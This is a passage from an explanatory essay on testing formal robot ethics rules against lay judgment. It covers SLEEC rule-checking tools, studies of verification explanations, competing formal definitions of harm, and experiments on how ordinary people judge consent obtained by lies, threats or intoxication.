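| A rule always conflicts with others | obeys every rule and triggers this one | there is no such run |
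| A rule is redundant | breaks this rule but obeys all the others | there is no such run |
| The rules are too restrictive | obeys every rule and achieves a stated purpose | there is no such run |
| The rules are insufficient | obeys every rule and still contains a stated concern | there is such a run |

Suppose the robot must call for support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. It must then leave within 25 minutes of the fall. If its designers also want it to stay with the user for 30 minutes, the rules are too restrictive.

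Many conflicts arise only in certain situations, and people can easily overlook them. Suppose one rule makes the robot open the curtains within 40 minutes of calling for support, and another forbids it to open them for 30 minutes after a certain request. If the request comes 5 minutes after the call, the ban ends at minute 35 and the robot has 5 minutes left. If the request comes after 10 minutes and the curtains are still closed, the ban lasts until the deadline, so the robot has to break one of the rules. N-Check searches for such situations, where the robot has not yet broken a rule but can no longer avoid breaking one. It misses some of them because it covers only conflicts in which one rule directly blocks the response that another requires.

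The solver's answer would mean little to a lawyer, so N-Check turns it into a diagnosis. If no suitable run exists, the solver proves this, and N-Check highlights the words in the rules that the proof depends on. A redundancy diagnosis, for instance, shows the unnecessary rule next to the rules that already guarantee its effect. If the rules are insufficient, the diagnosis is a short run in which the robot obeys every rule and the concern still occurs. For a conflict that depends on the situation, N-Check shows both a run and the highlighted rules.

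### Nine case studies

Feng and colleagues tried N-Check on nine systems, including an assistant for elderly people, a dressing robot, a drone that detects tree diseases, and a system that directs patients in an emergency department. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst, and three engineers wrote 233 rules in small teams. They reviewed the rules by hand before anyone ran the tool.

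N-Check analysed each rule set in under a minute. The abstract gives a total of 62 issues, but the detailed results add up to 68:

- 38 concerns that the rules failed to prevent
- 20 conflicts that occur only in certain situations
- 8 redundant rules
- 2 purposes that the rules made impossible

It found no rules that always conflict, probably because the manual review had already removed them. The remaining conflicts were harder to spot, each depending on two or three of the 20 to 33 measures in its rule set.

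The teams also dismissed six reported concerns as spurious. To do this, they had to read a run and decide whether it was really bad, which is close to what a lay judge does. In one case, they debated whether a patient should be able to disconnect the sensors that monitor their health. The solver could show that the rules allowed this, but not whether it was a harm or a right. Over half of the genuine issues were concerns that the rules failed to prevent. Adding a rule was the most common repair, at 60% of all changes.

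These numbers show that careful professionals can write a rule set, review it together and still miss dozens of problems, but not how well outsiders would do. The people who wrote the rules also co-authored the paper, though Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the people who developed the method. The study had no comparison group. The stakeholders estimated that using the tool instead of the manual review would have saved them at least 10 hours, but nobody tested this.

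N-Check also searches only for concerns that somebody has written down. If nobody on the team thinks of a son who lies about a video, no run will include that case.

### A measure called "humanAssents"

*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) presents an editor that combines these checks. Its assistive robot example includes a measure called humanAssents, described as a person's consent to a call to the emergency services. Two of the robot's rules conflict when somebody is on the floor, humanAssents is false and the smoke alarm goes off. One rule requires the robot to call the emergency services within 300 seconds of the alarm, but the other, which depends on assent, prevents the call.

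Finding this conflict is useful, and the designers can fix it by giving one rule priority. But the tool treats humanAssents only as a value that is true or false, so it would find the same conflict if the measure became true whenever the person nodded, or whenever a microphone picked up the word "okay". None of the checks in the table above tests whether the measure is true in the situations that people would call consent.

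The false value is just as unclear. humanAssents is false both for somebody who says "Don't call anyone, I only slipped" and for somebody who is unconscious, though most people would treat these two cases very differently. A rule that forbids the call without assent would fit the first person's wishes but leave the second without help. Adding more rules about humanAssents cannot distinguish the two cases, so the designers need another measure, such as whether the person can respond.

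The search for insufficient rules would not reveal a case where humanAssents misrepresents consent. The designers could state the concern that the robot calls for help without consent, but they would have to write it with humanAssents too. If the measure is true for a sedated person who murmurs yes, the murmur counts as consent in both the rule and the concern, so the solver finds nothing wrong.

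The check with lay judges could fill this gap. The designers would define humanAssents by a formula over more basic facts, as G1 and G2 define consent, and test that formula on vignettes. N-Check could help them decide which vignettes to test first. When it reports a conflict that depends on humanAssents, the designers know that the definition affects what the robot does in that situation. They could describe the person on the floor and the smoke alarm in plain language, vary what the person says or can say, and ask judges whether she agreed to the call. The verdicts would settle the value of humanAssents, but the designers would still have to decide whether the robot should call without her agreement when the house may be on fire.

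### Less information, faster repairs

The people who write SLEEC rules also have to understand the diagnoses. In a preliminary study, Kolyakov and colleagues asked eight people, including a doctor, a lawyer and two engineers, about the first version of the tool. This study probably overlaps with the N-Check study, since both report 233 rules, but it counts only 40 issues.

Participants complained most that the diagnoses contained too much information. Each run listed every measure at every moment, and the rule sets had 25 measures on average. For insufficient rules, participants also had to search the whole set to find a rule worth changing. The tool did not point out typing errors or undefined events, so they had to guess why a rule didn't work.

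The new version shows only the measures that appear in the conflicting rules, and for insufficient rules it lists the rules that mention the relevant events. Kolyakov and colleagues tested it with a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor. Each person used the old version on two systems and the new one on two others. All four were faster with the new version on both kinds of problem. On average, their time fell by about 43% for conflicts and 52% for insufficient rules.

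This is only weak evidence because it comes from four people. The new version also completes words as people type, which saves time however clear the diagnosis is. The researchers recorded how long people took and how much of the diagnosis they used, but not whether their repairs were good.

The result still suggests how to present a world state to lay judges. A full list of 25 facts would probably make the important ones hard to notice. But a filter that keeps only the facts in the formula would hide the ones that the formula wrongly ignores. If a vignette for G1 left out Mrs Hall's sedation because G1 doesn't mention capability, no judge could object on that ground.

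### Feeling sure and being right

Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023), in *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, measured whether people's answers were right. Their participants were 13 engineers at Bosch, the German car-parts manufacturer, all with some knowledge of formal methods. They had to work out why the requirements for the parts of a system did not together imply the requirement for the whole.

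In the first round, the engineers saw a model checker's raw output for a simple airbag system, which consisted of a long formula and a violating trace with the variables' values in each state. They then watched a video about a method for explaining such traces. In the second round, they saw an explained trace for a more complex power-steering system. The explanation gave the conflicting requirements in English, the parts they belonged to, the state where the error occurred, and the value the variable should have had.

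| Out of 13 engineers | Raw output (airbag) | Explained trace (steering) |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the inconsistent components | 8 | 10 |
| Identified all the inconsistent requirements | 4 | 9 |
| Gave the correct reason | 4 | 11 |
| Proposed a correct repair | 4 | 9 |
| Said that they had understood the output | 6 | 12 |
| Agreed that the output made them confident they understood the problem | 6 | 13 |

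The explanations probably helped, because the engineers did better with them even though seven found the steering system difficult, compared with two for the airbag system. Kaleeswaran and colleagues had also made the raw output easier to understand than usual by highlighting the inconsistent requirements. But every engineer saw the raw output first, so some of the improvement could come from practice, and there was no control group to measure this. The participants also knew that their company had developed the explanations, which may have made their opinions more favourable.

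When they had seen only the raw output, some of the engineers knew that they did not understand the problem. After reading the explanation, all 13 felt more confident that they understood it, but four had not found all the inconsistent requirements, and four had not proposed a correct repair.

A reader can find a well-written vignette easy to read and still miss the important fact, so the designers should check judges' understanding with factual questions about the scenario instead of asking them whether they understood it.

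The explanations tell an engineer which value a variable should have had, which is helpful because the requirement determines the right value. Designers should not copy this feature when testing a grounding, because the formula's answer is in doubt. Judges who read that the robot "correctly recorded Mrs Hall's consent" may simply agree, especially given the approval bias in the capture-the-flag experiments. Designers should hide the formula's answer until the judges have given their verdicts.

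### Repairs suggested by a language model

*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) presents SLEEC-LLM, which uses a language model to explain conflicts in any set of SLEEC rules. In one example, a rule requires a robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a fall, while another forbids the call during those two minutes if the emergency level is low. The model checker reports the conflict as a list of events followed by a row of "tocks", each standing for one unit of time. SLEEC-LLM gives this list, the rules and a description of the system to the language model, which describes the situation in English, identifies the conflicting rules and suggests two repairs.

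Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology tested the tool on rule sets that each contained four deliberate faults. They had 25 minutes per task. One group started with the rules for a care robot and the other with those for a forest drone, both with help from the language model. The groups then swapped systems and worked without the model.

With the language model, both groups fixed all four faults, one in 12.5 minutes and the other in the full 25. Without it, both ran out of time after fixing two. The average time per repair was 63% lower with the model. Both groups used the model first, so practice should have made the manual task easier, which strengthens the result, but tiredness could have made it harder. With only two groups, the size of the difference is very uncertain.

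A group's repair succeeded when the model checker found no more faults in its rules. In the example of the fall, deleting either rule would pass this test, but one deletion produces a robot that calls for help after every fall and the other produces a robot that stays silent after minor falls. A language model that suggests repairs therefore speeds up work that a solver can already check, and may encourage people to accept a choice about values because it removes an error message. Before adopting a repair, the designers could show people a scenario in which the old and new rules lead to different actions.

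### Scenario tests in a commercial product

Amazon sells a tool that covers most of the check. The tool, called Automated Reasoning checks, is part of Bedrock, a service for building AI applications. It translates a customer's documents into logical rules, written as variables and formulas, and compares a chatbot's answers with them. A customer might use it to make sure that a chatbot describes the company's parental leave policy correctly.

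According to Amazon's documentation, the software generates scenarios from these rules and shows them to a reviewer, starting with those most likely to be wrong. The reviewer gives each scenario a thumbs up or a thumbs down and can explain an objection in ordinary language. The software turns the explanation into a proposed change to the rules. If the policy contained G1, a reviewer could reject the scenario in which a sedated person says yes and write "She was too drowsy to decide." A suitable change would add the condition that separates G2 from G1.

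Separate tests cover how the software translates ordinary text into the variables, because a good rule can still give a bad result if the software misreads what somebody said. If Mrs Hall answers "Oh, go on then", the robot has to decide whether that makes "answered yes" true. A scenario that states that she answered yes would not test this step.

The product shows that a company can offer this kind of review to customers who don't write logic. Its documentation explains the features but doesn't show that reviewers catch the faults that matter. To measure that, somebody would have to plant known faults in a set of policies and compare how many reviewers find using the scenarios with how many they find by reading the rules. A parental leave policy would also be an easier test than a definition of consent, because the company that wrote the policy can say what it meant.

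## Formal definitions of harm tested against cases

Nobody has the authority to say what "harm" means in the way an employer can say what its leave policy means. Philosophers have tested definitions of harm much as designers would test a grounding. One proposes a definition, another describes a case where it seems to give the wrong answer, and somebody revises it. The main difference is that the philosophers usually judge the cases themselves. In 2022, two groups of researchers turned this work into formulas that a computer can evaluate, and the groups still disagree about several cases.

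### Worse off than otherwise

The standard starting point is the *counterfactual comparative account*. As Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states it, an event is harmful overall for a person if she is better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur than she is as a result of it. The "closest possible world" is roughly how things would have gone otherwise. If U measures how well off she is, the event harms her when

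U(what happened) < U(what would have happened without the event).

This comparison needs more information than the consent formulas did. A program can work out G1 from a single world state, but if Mrs Hall took a pill and then fell ill, that state alone doesn't show whether the pill harmed her, because she might have fallen ill anyway. The world model therefore needs causal equations, which state how each variable depends on the others, so that a program can change one event and recompute the rest. The judge also needs to know what would have happened otherwise, so a vignette about harm has to state this or let her infer it.

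### Expected loss against a default action

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) quantifies the comparison. Its example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but doctors prefer treatment 1 because it never kills a patient who would otherwise have lived.

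For a finite number of possible outcomes, their formula for the harm done by an action is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y\* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}

- a is the action taken, x the circumstances and y the outcome.
- ā is the *default action* with which a is compared. Here it is giving no treatment.
- y\* is an outcome that the default action could have led to, and P is its probability given what actually happened. The sum covers every such outcome.
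- U is the person's utility, a number for how good an outcome is for her. The "max" counts only the outcomes in which the default would have been better for her.

Let U be 1 if the patient survives and 0 if she dies. In the model, half of all patients are robust enough to survive untreated and, independently, 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Treatment 2 harms patients who are both, so its expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The expected harm of treatment 1 is zero. If a patient dies after treatment 2, nobody can tell whether she was robust, so the expected harm to her is 0.5.

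An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between the two treatments. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty proportional to the harm. In a model of the drug aripiprazole, they find that a dose slightly below the one with the greatest average effect reduces expected harm by 90% and the average effect by only 2%. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, any objective that depends only on actions, circumstances and outcomes favours needlessly harmful actions in some changed environment, even after retraining. A robot that learns only from ratings of outcomes therefore can't be relied on to avoid harm in this sense.

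### Causing an outcome below a default level

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, also use a default, but theirs is a level of utility, d, instead of an action. Suppose an event leads to outcome o. The event harms the person if two conditions hold:

- **H1:** U(o) < d, so the outcome is worse than the default level.
- **H2:** The event, rather than some alternative, caused o rather than a better outcome o′.

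It *strictly* harms her if a third condition also holds:

- **H3:** U(o) ≤ U(o″), where o″ is what would really have happened under that alternative.

The outcomes o′ and o″ can differ because of how the definition treats causation. To test whether an event caused an outcome, one may change the event while holding other variables at their actual values. This artificial comparison gives o′, whereas o″ is the outcome when the event changes and nothing else is held fixed.

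H1 alone would not be enough. Beckers and colleagues describe a disease for which surgery brings only temporary relief. A successful operation leaves the patient below the default of being alive and healthy, but it would be odd to say the operation harmed her. Under H2, it does not count as harm because no alternative would have given her a better outcome.

### The same four cases under each definition

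The philosopher Ben Bradley imagined a case with a backup cause. Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive. The counterfactual account implies that the heart attack did not harm him, since he would have died anyway. Bradley found this so unsatisfactory that he called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing the notion.

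Beckers and colleagues avoid this result by distinguishing death by heart attack from death by cannonball. The cannonball kills Batman only if his heart is still beating, so it doesn't kill him. If we hold fixed that the cannonball doesn't kill him and remove the heart attack, he lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and if the default is being alive, it harmed him.

Richens and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. Their basic formula gives zero harm because Bob would have lost the clubs anyway. They add a second version that ignores selected causal paths, in this case the effect of Alice's theft on Eve. This version compares the theft with a situation in which neither Alice nor Eve steals the clubs, so the harm to Bob equals their full value.

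In a case about failing to give a benefit, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the counterfactual account counts this as harm. The two newer definitions don't, as long as the default is for Robin to have no clubs.

Bob is the driver of an autonomous car that is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary car, and he would need 10 seconds to react. The car steers into a safety fence, which injures him less than the collision would have. Beckers and colleagues set his utility at 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if his car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car. Hitting the fence left Bob better off than doing nothing would have, so under the counterfactual account it did not harm him. Under Beckers and colleagues' own definition, it harmed him because the crash into the fence caused an injury, but it did not strictly harm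 him.

Bob may reply that the car should have alerted him, because he could have swerved around the obstacle. If the model includes this option and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. Whether the car harmed him therefore depends on which options the designers list. Similarly, if a rescuer breaks a drowning woman's arm while pulling her out of a river, whether the rescue harmed her depends partly on whether the model includes a way of saving her without breaking her arm.

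*A risk that does not come about.* Suppose a patient receives treatment 2 and survives. Under all three definitions, the treatment did not harm her, because no alternative would have led to a better outcome than survival. Only Richens and colleagues' formula also gives an expected harm before the treatment, which is 0.1.

| Case | Counterfactual account | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues |
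|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack before the cannonball | no harm | none by the basic formula, harm if the cannonball's path is ignored | harm |
| Golf clubs not given | harm | no harm if keeping them is the default | no harm if having none is the default |
| Car hits the fence instead of doing nothing | no harm | none by the basic formula, harm if the prevented collision is ignored | harm, but not strict harm |
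| Patient survives treatment 2 | no harm | none afterwards, 0.1 expected beforehand | no harm |

The last row may matter less for a safety specification. The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues limits the *probability* that something bad happens, so a designer can restrict risky treatments without counting the risk itself as harm. The first row is more serious because a specification usually prohibits harm, and the dangerous error is to wrongly exclude a harmful act. A robot that used the simple counterfactual account could rob Mrs Hall whenever another thief was waiting to rob her.

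### Repairs that create new counterexamples

Holding facts fixed gives the expected answer about Batman, but Richens and colleagues describe a case where it seems to give the wrong one. A soldier is drowning, and his officer could swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier if the officer tries, and another will if he doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier.

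The first sharpshooter did not actually fire. If we hold that fixed and let the officer attempt the rescue, the soldier lives. By Beckers and colleagues' definition, the officer therefore harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died whatever the officer did. H3 doesn't rule out this verdict, because it allows ties. Batman's case has almost the same structure, since the backup cause there also stayed inactive. People who want different answers for the two cases probably care that the officer only failed to act, or that he could not have saved the soldier.

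In another of their counterexamples, Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs, and Eve robs him. Eve would not have dared to rob him if he had been holding a golf club, but Alice doesn't know that. For the robbery to count as harm, the default level d must be higher than Bob's utility after being robbed. But then Alice harmed him too, because he ended up below the default and her gift would have prevented it. No single value of d gives the answer most people would presumably want, that Eve harmed Bob and Alice didn't.

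The alternative that Richens and colleagues offer leaves more to the modeller. They compare two stories:

- Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2.
- Alice shoots Bob, who dies painlessly, because Eve is about to torture him to death.

They judge that Alice harmed Bob in the first story but, in the morally relevant sense, not in the second. Both stories have the same causal equations and the same ranking of outcomes, so no single formula over those inputs can give different answers for them. In the same way, no formula over Mrs Hall's five variables could give different answers for her son's honest request and his deceptive one. Richens and colleagues get different answers by ignoring Alice's effect on Eve in the first story and including it in the second. They justify this by why Alice acted, but her purpose isn't a variable in the model, so the modeller has to account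 for it by hand. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing which causal paths to count gives the modeller too much freedom to tailor the results.

Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, defends a revised comparative account designed to handle backup causes. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, abandon both the comparative and the causal accounts and define harm by an event's negative influence on well-being. A designer who needs a definition now can't assume that philosophers will soon agree on one.

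### When every option is harmful

Even a definition that matches people's verdicts can make a bad rule. Suppose a specification forbids the autonomous car to harm its driver, as Beckers and colleagues define harm. Driving into the fence harms Bob, and doing nothing strictly harms him. If these are the only options, the car can't obey the rule. Prohibiting only strict harm solves the problem here, because the car may then drive into the fence.

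But strict harm can also be unavoidable. Beckers and colleagues describe a person who must choose which of two children lives, when both choices are equally bad. By their definition, either choice strictly harms the person choosing. A rescue robot forbidden to cause strict harm would have no permitted action in such a case, although most people would want it to save one of the children. The designers could instead require the robot to do as little harm as possible, but that needs a measure of harm as well as a definition. Lay judges could agree with the definition in every case and never notice this problem, so the designers also need to ask them what the robot should do.

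### Evidence from lay people

The verdicts in these cases are mostly the philosophers' own, and the papers often introduce them with "intuitively". A brief search found no experiment that asked lay people whether somebody was harmed in these four kinds of case, so the definitions remain largely untested against ordinary usage.

The nearest study, *How the Source, Inevitability and Means of Bringing About Harm Interact* (2011), investigated how ordinary people's moral judgments depend on whether a harm was inevitable, how directly someone caused it, and where it came from. Inevitability is close to having a backup cause. Fränken and colleagues likewise varied whether a harm would have happened anyway, but asked whether the action was permissible. Richens and colleagues cite psychological research by Waldmann and Dieterich, according to which people are more likely to attribute harm when someone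 causes it directly than when it is a side effect. This gives some support to a definition that treats direct and indirect paths differently.

None of this shows how people use the word "harm". Someone can think that an action harmed a person but was still permissible, as when a surgeon amputates a leg to save a life. Conversely, a reader who says that Alice did not harm Bob by shooting him may mean only that she was right to shoot him. If designers took that answer as evidence of what "harm" means, they might change the definition to exclude killing whenever the killer means well.

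To avoid this, they could ask separately whether the person was harmed, whether the agent harmed her, and whether the agent acted wrongly. The soldier's case would be a good first test. If most judges say that he was harmed but that the officer didn't harm him, the definition needs to distinguish causing a harm from failing to prevent one. If they blame the officer too, Richens and colleagues' counterexample is much weaker.

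### Unsafe situations from injury reports

Robotics researchers have instead collected large numbers of unsafe situations before settling on a definition of harm. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, built the ASIMOV Benchmark from images of real scenes and from hospitals' reports of human injuries. They used text and image generators to turn this material into safety tests for AI models that control robots. The collection contains 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions.

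They also developed a way to generate *constitutions* (written rules that steer a robot's behaviour) from real-world data. Generated constitutions achieved an alignment rate of up to 84.3% on the benchmark, higher than using no constitution or one that people had written. Perhaps rules derived from many cases cover situations that human authors forget. The professionals in Feng and colleagues' study, for example, missed dozens of problems in their own rules.

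Still, at 84.3% accuracy, about one answer in six is wrong by the benchmark's standard. The overall rate combines false inclusions with false exclusions, so a robot that refuses harmless requests could score the same as one that carries out harmful ones. The rate is also only as good a guide to ordinary usage as the benchmark's answers.

The injury reports are valuable because they come from outside the design team. Hospital staff have probably seen accidents with stairs and hot drinks that no engineer would invent. But people rarely go to hospital because somebody humiliated them, withheld a benefit, or exposed them to a risk that came to nothing. The reports would therefore supply many clear physical harms but few of the cases on which the three definitions differ.

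A constitution also does not ground the word "harm", because a written rule such as "do not harm the resident" leaves it undefined. Sermanet and colleagues argue that such rules are a good medium for governing robots because people can read and change them. The constitutions could also help designers decide which situations to show to judges.

### The default is the hardest part to test

Both newer definitions depend on a default, and which default is chosen can determine whether someone was harmed. Beckers and colleagues compare the case of Robin's golf clubs with one in which Batman doesn't tip a waiter. The two cases have the same causal structure and can have the same utilities. They find it natural to say that Batman harmed the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and almost always get them, but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip.

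Defaults affect the size of a harm as well. In the model of the two treatments, each patient also has a 40% chance of being resistant to treatment 1, independent of the other traits. The expected harm of each action then depends on which action it is compared with:

| Action taken | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
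| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 |

For example, treatment 1 harms nobody compared with no treatment. But 16% of patients would die on treatment 1 but would survive on treatment 2, because they are not robust, are resistant to treatment 1, and are not allergic to treatment 2 (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8).

The zeros on the diagonal led to a dispute. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a severe, very rare allergic reaction to the treatment. If the default is what the guidelines recommend, the treatment and the default are the same, so the formula gives zero harm. Beckers and colleagues consider this a fault in the definition. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a baseline, and that the natural baseline in this case is no treatment.

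Norcross, a philosopher, argues that only comparative statements are correct, such as that an act made things worse for someone than a particular alternative would have. In *Some Acts Really Harm*, Eggleston defends ordinary statements such as "this act harmed her". If Norcross is right, designers should ask a judge whether Mrs Hall is worse off than if the robot had done some named thing instead, rather than whether the robot harmed her. That question would be easier to answer and to formalise, but a specification would have to name the right alternative for every situation.

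When designers do ask about "harm", the scenario has to state or imply what the person was owed. Suppose they want to know whether the robot can harm Mrs Hall by not bringing her tea:

- "The robot did not bring Mrs Hall any tea this afternoon."
- "The robot has brought Mrs Hall tea every afternoon for a year. Today it did not."
- "Mrs Hall pays for a service that includes afternoon tea. Today the robot did not bring it."

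The version with the paid service nearly determines the verdict, while the shortest version leaves judges to guess what she could expect. If the verdicts differ, the judges may be applying one definition to three different defaults. That would differ from a framing effect, in which the wording changes but the relevant facts don't.

Defining the default as whatever usually happens, as the version about past afternoons suggests, would be dangerous for a robot that can change what usually happens. If the robot was rough with Mrs Hall every morning, rough handling would become the default and no longer count as harm. A default based on what she is entitled to avoids this problem, but somebody has to write down her entitlements, and people may disagree about them as much as they do about harm.

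A free choice of default also makes a definition hard to refute. If Robin's utility is 1 with the golf clubs and 0 without them, the designers can set the default d to 1 when judges say that Batman harmed him and to 0 when they say he didn't. Beckers and colleagues see this flexibility as an advantage, because it shows precisely what people disagree about. But the case doesn't test the definition if the designers choose the default after seeing the verdict.

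One remedy is to ask one group of judges what the person could reasonably expect, set the default from their answers, and then ask a different group whether she was harmed. The second group's verdicts can then contradict the formula's prediction. Designers can also look for sets of verdicts that no default would fit, as in the story of Alice's golf clubs and Eve's robbery.

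## Formal definitions of consent tested against lay verdicts

Researchers have asked lay people about consent far more directly than about harm. The answers show that most people count some agreements as consent that lawyers and philosophers would reject. A definition could therefore match lay verdicts perfectly and still be wrong in the view of experts. Adding more scenarios or more respondents can't solve this problem.

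### What makes a yes valid

*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* gives three conditions for valid consent: the person must be capable of autonomous decisions, consent voluntarily, and understand what she is authorising. European data-protection law also requires consent to be specific and lets people withdraw it.

Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, applies the idea to software agents. One of his examples is an app that posts a picture of Alice with her friends and so needs the friends' consent as well as hers. He complains that AI researchers use consent as a label without representing what it means, which is also the trouble with the humanAssents measure in the SLEEC example. His paper offers nine criteria but no formulas. The table matches eight of them to the usual conditions and shows what a world model would have to represent:

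| Condition | Facts the model needs | Singh's criteria | In G1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | what she believes about the purpose and the recipient, and whether anyone misled her | truth, honesty | no |
| Capacity | whether she can understand and decide now, whether she is paying attention, her age | capacity, cognition, attention, statutes | age only |
| Voluntariness | threats, pressure, the asker's power over her | free will, power | no |
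| Specificity | which act, recipient and period her yes covered | none | no |
| Revocability | whether she has taken her answer back | none | yes |

The ninth criterion, visibility, means that the person communicates her consent, which G1 covers with "answered yes". A designer who wanted all five conditions could extend G2, the definition that requires capability:

**G4** = G2 ∧ ¬misled ∧ ¬threatened ∧ covers this use

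Here "covers this use" means that the robot does what Mrs Hall agreed to and sends the video to the person she had in mind.

Like capability in G2, some of these facts are hard for a robot to find out, such as why her son wants the video. Singh cites the legal theorist Larry Alexander, who distinguishes wrongdoing, which is acting without a person's true consent, from culpability, which is acting without believing that she consented. A robot that the son has fooled would do wrong without being culpable. Each added condition makes the rule harder to comply with, so the designers have a reason to ask which conditions are part of the ordinary meaning of "consent".

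### Agreement obtained by a lie

*Commonsense Consent* (Sommers, 2020) gave American adults short stories in which one person lies to get another's agreement. In each story, the deceived person would have refused if she had known the truth, and the liar knows this. In one, Ellen refuses to sleep with married men, Frank falsely tells her he isn't married, and she agrees. Participants rated whether Ellen consented on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much").

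| The lie | Participants | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| A man says that he is not married | 100 | 77 |
| A surgeon says that insurance will pay for an ankle operation | 97 | 67 |
| Police say they are looking for drugs when they want to find guns | 58 | 82 |
| A researcher misstates the purpose of a study | 51 | 73 |
| A seller says that a house has no termites | 48 | 73 |
| A man says he does not have HIV, and then transmits it | 52 | 49 |

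A grounding gives a yes or a no, so the designers need to know how many ratings fell on each side of the midpoint as well as the average. Only 12% of participants rated Ellen's consent below the midpoint, and 32% gave it the full 100. For the ankle operation, 66% rated consent above the midpoint. Ratings for the HIV story were widely spread, and about half of participants saw the encounter as nonconsensual, so the average of 49 does not mean that people found the case middling.

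Sommers repeated the first five stories with a nationally representative sample, of whom 231 passed an attention check. Most participants saw consent in all five. They still disapproved of the liars. The people who read about Frank rated his behaviour 85 out of 100 for wrongness and gave him 13 for likeability.

To test whether agreement obtained by a lie has any moral weight, Sommers compared it with a refusal. A patient is about to have ankle surgery, and her surgeon offers to fix a bunion on her other foot at the same time. She wants this only if her insurance will pay. In one version the surgeon falsely tells her it will, and she says yes. In the other he tells her the truth, she says no, and he operates anyway. The average consent rating was 42 after the lie and 8 after the refusal. Participants also thought the surgeon deserved less punishment when he lied to get her agreement than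 when he operated after she refused.

So people do give weight to agreement obtained by a lie, but 42 is below the midpoint. When Sommers asked participants to vote as jurors, 60% of those who read about the lie said the surgeon had committed battery, which she defined for them as intentionally touching someone without authorisation. Of those who read about the refusal, 69% said so, and the difference was not significant. This fits poorly with the claim that people generally regard deceived agreement as valid consent. Perhaps they associate stricter conditions with "authorisation" than with "consent".

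### Threats, drink and impersonation

The pattern changes when the pressure is a threat. In another pair of stories, Kevin gets Ann to sleep with him either by lying about being married or by threatening to spread an embarrassing secret. People in a pilot study had rated the lie and the threat as about equally wrong. Among 111 new participants, the average consent rating was 76 for the lie and 31 for the threat. These participants explained that Ann could have said no when Kevin lied to her but had no real choice when he blackmailed her.

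A further experiment with 151 people added a story in which Kevin buys Ann drinks until she can hardly stand. On a seven-point scale, agreement that the sex was consensual averaged 5.5 for the lie, 3.9 for the drunkenness and 3.2 for the blackmail threat. Drunkenness is a less clear case than blackmail because its average was close to the midpoint of 4.

Most people also think some lies defeat consent. When a woman thought she was agreeing to sex with her boyfriend but was talking to his twin brother, participants rated her consent at 26 out of 100 on average. Sommers considered two explanations. A partner's identity may matter more to the person deceived than other facts do, or it may be part of what she is agreeing to. She tested them with 604 people and three everyday stories. In one, Brett volunteers for a medical demonstration because he wants to help students learn. The professor either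 lies about whether the students will learn anything or, in another version, says he will examine Brett's abdomen but examines his ears. Participants thought the lie about learning mattered more to Brett, but they saw less consent when the professor examined the wrong part of his body.

The law has a similar distinction between *fraud in the factum*, a lie about the act itself, and *fraud in the inducement*, a lie about a reason for agreeing to it. Critics complain that nobody can say in a principled way what belongs to the act itself. The psychological explanation has the same problem, since a feature could count as essential merely because lies about it defeat consent. *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023) therefore calls for a measure of "essence" that does not rely on consent. A designer also needs such a measure, because "covers this use" has no definite value until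 somebody decides which features of the video belong to its use.

Lay judges have more trouble noticing pressure that a story leaves unstated. According to Behavioral Scientist's *How Psychology Could Change the Way We Understand Consent*, over 90% of police searches in the United States rely on consent, and in some cases more than 99% of people agree. In experiments, Sommers and Vanessa Bohns found that outsiders thought it was easier to refuse a request than the people who received it did. Lay judges are outsiders too, so they may overlook how hard it is for Mrs Hall to refuse a robot she depends on.

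### Being able to decide

Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, asked whether people must decide carefully for their consent to count, or only be able to. Each experiment had three versions. One person thinks a request through, another could do so but doesn't bother, and a third is incapable of it. All three say yes. The table gives the average agreement, from 1 to 7, that the consent was valid:

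| Experiment | Thinks it through | Could, but doesn't | Cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, sex or a police search (364 people) | 6.0 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Surgery, with a specific failing such as impulsiveness (384 people) | 6.2 | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Sale of a bracelet (153 people) | 5.8 | 4.8 | 2.8 |

Careless decisions made little difference in the two surgery experiments, even when surgery was the wrong choice for the patient in the story. The bracelet story produced a significant drop, but its participants also doubted that the careless owner, who was recovering in hospital, was as capable as described. The results support a variable for capability but give little support to one for careful thought.

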